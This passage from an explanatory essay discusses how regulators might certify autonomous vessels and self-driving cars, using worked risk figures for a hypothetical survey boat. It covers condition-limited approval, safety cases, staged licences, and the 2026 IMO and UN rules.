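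Suppose 100 copies of each design sail once, on the same day. Both fleets have four failures on average, but the chance of more than 20 failures is almost zero for the first design and about 10% for the second. An insurer with only enough money for 20 failures could safely cover the first fleet but would risk ruin by covering the second. If the copies sailed one after another, the owner could stop after the first few failures, which is a good reason not to launch a whole fleet at once.

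The interval also matters when the law sets a tolerable risk. Suppose a law requires 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 0.95. For the survey vessel, the probability of this is only about 88%. The regulator would have to refuse approval, even though the expected benefit of approval outweighs the expected harm.

Finally, the decision-maker may be able to wait and test more, but further tests are worth paying for only if they could change the decision. Here there is a 12% chance that the true success rate is below 0.95, in which case approval loses money. That loss averages about £12 per mission over all possible rates, which is the most that perfect knowledge of the success rate could save.

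Over 1,000 missions, that is about £12,000. If each trial costs £500, the owner could justify at most 24 more, which would hardly change an estimate already based on 1,200. For a fleet that will carry out 50,000 missions, the limit is about £600,000, and a few hundred more trials might be good value. These figures account only for uncertainty about the success rate in the tested winds. A first trial at night could be worth much more, because nobody has any idea how the system would perform.

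### Approving only some conditions

A wind limit would do more for this vessel than any further testing in the same conditions. Approval gains about £1,500 per mission below 10 knots and about £700 between 10 and 20 knots, but loses about £8,000 between 20 and 30 knots. Without a limit, the average gain is £230 per mission because the losses in strong wind cancel most of the gains from the other missions.

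If the regulator allows the vessel to work only in winds below 20 knots, its success probability rises to 97.9%. The average gain per planned mission rises to about £1,030, with a crewed boat doing the tenth of the work that falls on windy days. The expected cost of failures, which should matter to the insurer, drops from about £1,680 to £810 per mission at sea. The true success rate is also almost certainly above 0.95, so the vessel would satisfy the strict law as well.

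The general rule is to approve the system for each condition in which it beats the threshold, without letting good results in some conditions offset bad results in others. But someone must be able to recognise each condition in time. "No strong wind" is a workable limit because forecasts and instruments exist, but "no badly behaved fishing boats" is not, because operators can't identify those boats in time.

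The report groups all winds from 10 to 20 knots into one condition, but most of the failures in that range may have happened near 20. The regulator should look at those missions individually before setting a wind limit. The wind can also rise during a survey, so the vessel needs a margin below the limit at departure and a tested way of getting home.

The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) includes limits of this kind. Each ship's safety certificate comes with a record of its environmental, geographical and operational limits, including how they change when equipment has partly failed. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its own design limits. If the ship as a whole goes outside its envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have already defined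 and assessed. The ship also has to keep detailed electronic records for at least 30 days, which authorities can request, so an owner who regularly ignored a wind limit would leave evidence.

### Is behavioural evidence enough?

All of these decisions are based on what the vessel did. Perez and colleagues think an aviation authority can certify an aircraft from its behaviour, without examining how its software works, but others think this is not nearly enough.

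In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate, Grier and colleagues argue that testing cannot give the confidence required for machines that make life-critical decisions. Formal methods, which check every state a program can reach, also give evidence about how it decides. Tate and Sparrow made a similar case against black-box testing in 2018.

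Showing through trials that a risk is low enough is hardest for rare disasters. Suppose the survey vessel never entered shallow water in its 1,200 missions. That supports an upper limit on the grounding rate of about 1 in 400 missions. If a grounding could spill fuel into a nature reserve, the regulator may want a limit of 1 in 100,000, and the port would need centuries of trials to demonstrate it.

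The builder could add design evidence by fitting a simple device that reads the echo sounder and stops the engine in shallow water, whatever the steering software orders. The device would have few enough states for engineers to check them all. Tate and colleagues describe monitors that switch a system to a safer alternative in this way, and point out that someone then has to verify the monitor. This check would not cover a broken echo sounder or a boat that drifts aground with its engine stopped, but engineers can test for both directly.

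The best argument against judging designs is that a design is only a prediction of behaviour, and a vessel that hits a ferry does the same harm however elegant its design. An authority that judges designs will also tend to favour the kinds it already understands. For some systems, an assessor may be able to interpret little of the design. A neural network that recognises boats, for example, contains millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule about boats.

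Tate and colleagues concede part of this, saying that formal methods have trouble with large programs and that autonomous software strains current techniques. But they also call formal methods the only way to analyse future autonomous decision-making robustly, which seems too strong. One method they recommend, statistical model checking, runs the whole system many times in simulation and estimates its probability of success from how many runs succeed. Perez and colleagues do much the same thing, so the two sides differ here mostly in terminology.

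### Safety cases

Many industries already combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from the hazards. For the survey vessel, one claim might be that it will not run into a kayak. The argument could rest on four pieces of evidence:

- trials in which the camera detected kayaks at 300 metres in daylight;
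- a check that the pictures used to train the camera software included kayaks among waves;
- tests or a proof that the steering software turns away from every object the camera reports;
- trials in which somebody disconnected the camera and the vessel stopped.

The second item is design evidence, which a purely behavioural assessor would not have. It could matter a lot, because if no kayaks were out during the 1,200 missions, the 95.6% contains no information about them, and someone would have to think about hazards to notice the omission.

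Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, regard safety cases as the foundation and propose a way to produce the evidence about AI that goes into them. They start from IEC 61508, an established engineering standard. Under this standard, engineers analyse the hazards and set a target for each safety function, and stricter targets require more rigorous evidence. However, the standard was written for systems that behave predictably.

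Barker and colleagues therefore add a technical report from 2024 that sorts AI by how well the existing standards fit it. Rule-based software that does not learn in service can follow the standards unchanged. Learned software, such as a system for recognising ships, needs additional methods. Barker and colleagues want separate acceptance criteria for its data, its training and its final decisions. Only the decisions are behaviour in Perez's sense.

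A safety case is only as complete as its list of hazards, and the company that writes it usually wants it approved. A long, well-organised argument can be persuasive without being right. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, recommends safety cases to the shipping industry, but reports that many people in it have little experience with rules that set goals instead of prescribing equipment. This has delayed approvals, even for trials.

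The amount of design evidence a regulator demands should depend on how much harm a rare failure could do. For a small survey boat with a threshold of 0.95, the trials provide most of the evidence needed. For a ferry carrying 300 passengers, the same trials would provide very little of it, and a regulator who accepted them alone would mostly be assuming, without evidence, that the ferry is safe.

### Licences that widen in stages

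Several proposals would treat autonomous systems like learner drivers, who start under supervision and gain privileges gradually. Barker and colleagues expect most autonomous vessels to mix autonomous and remote control for some time, and recommend widening their permitted operations step by step as the evidence grows. Tate and colleagues point out that formal methods could help write the early licences. A proof usually holds only under stated preconditions, which translate naturally into restrictions on where and when the system may operate.

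IMO has adopted a version of this. A ship can receive a provisional certificate before its full-scale tests if its individual systems have passed their own tests and the authorities have accepted any simulation results. The certificate is valid only for a stated period and area. During the full-scale tests the ship should have extra protection, such as a different division of work between people and machines from the one planned for final service.

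For the survey vessel, the first licence might cover daylight and winds below 20 knots, with one operator watching each vessel. It should also include a condition for suspension, such as more than 10 failures in the first 200 missions. Under that rule, a vessel with the estimated success rate of 97.9% would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being suspended. If its true rate were only 90%, perhaps because the trials overestimated its performance, the chance would be about 99%.

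The comparison with learner drivers can mislead, though. A teenager who drives for a year in daylight learns a lot that helps at night, but a fixed program learns nothing, and its daytime record may be weak evidence of how well its cameras work in the dark. Time spent operating in one set of conditions is therefore a poor reason to extend a licence to others. The owner should first have to run supervised trials in the new conditions.

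Tate and colleagues conclude that most systems that keep learning in service will need continuous certification. In practice that would mean repeating at least some of the tests at regular intervals, and being willing to narrow a licence as well as widen it.

### The rules in late 2026

The main international rules compare machines with people instead of setting a required probability of success. For ships, the IMO asks for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The applicant and the national authority must agree on more detailed criteria and a plan for testing against them. The plan should cover faults, unexpected inputs and the fallback states. Simulation can contribute, but it "should not replace full-scale testing".

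Some of the code's requirements are behavioural. For example, an autonomous navigation system should keep the ship within set limits of its planned route, which is a performance index with an acceptable range. Others, such as the requirement that decisions to change course be "timely", still need a numerical limit. The code also requires a hazard analysis and transparent, explainable software, so behavioural evidence alone would not satisfy it. Developers who use neural networks may find explainability the hardest requirement to meet. Repairs and updates that could affect the software's stability require another survey.

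The code is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), governments will first gain experience with it. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. It also invites governments to apply the code as far as practicable to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which could include the survey vessel.

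To use IMO's standard, an assessor needs a record of how crewed ships perform. Suppose crewed boats fail on 30 of every 1,000 surveys in winds below 20 knots. With the wind limit, the survey vessel's estimated failure rate is 21 per 1,000, with an interval of 12 to 31, so the probability that it performs at least as well as crewed boats is about 96%. But few operators of crewed boats record every time they come within 500 metres of another vessel, so the figure of 30 would probably be the least reliable number in the calculation.

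In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation that requires self-driving cars to match or exceed a competent human driver, as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must supply evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. They must also have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on their cars after sale. This regulation too combines evidence about behaviour with evidence about how the company works.

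The reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. WAM reported that it would do so in about a month, while an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027, which seems the safer date. Under one of the two treaties, a car produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the other treaty, which has no such arrangement. Results broken down by driving condition matter more where approvals carry across borders, because a car tested mostly on dry roads could go on sale somewhere with long, icy winters.

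Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crash half as often as the drivers in that benchmark, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be a 64% reduction against them. On the same assumption, a car that crashed 40% less often than the average driver would make the roads safer but still fall short of the British standard.
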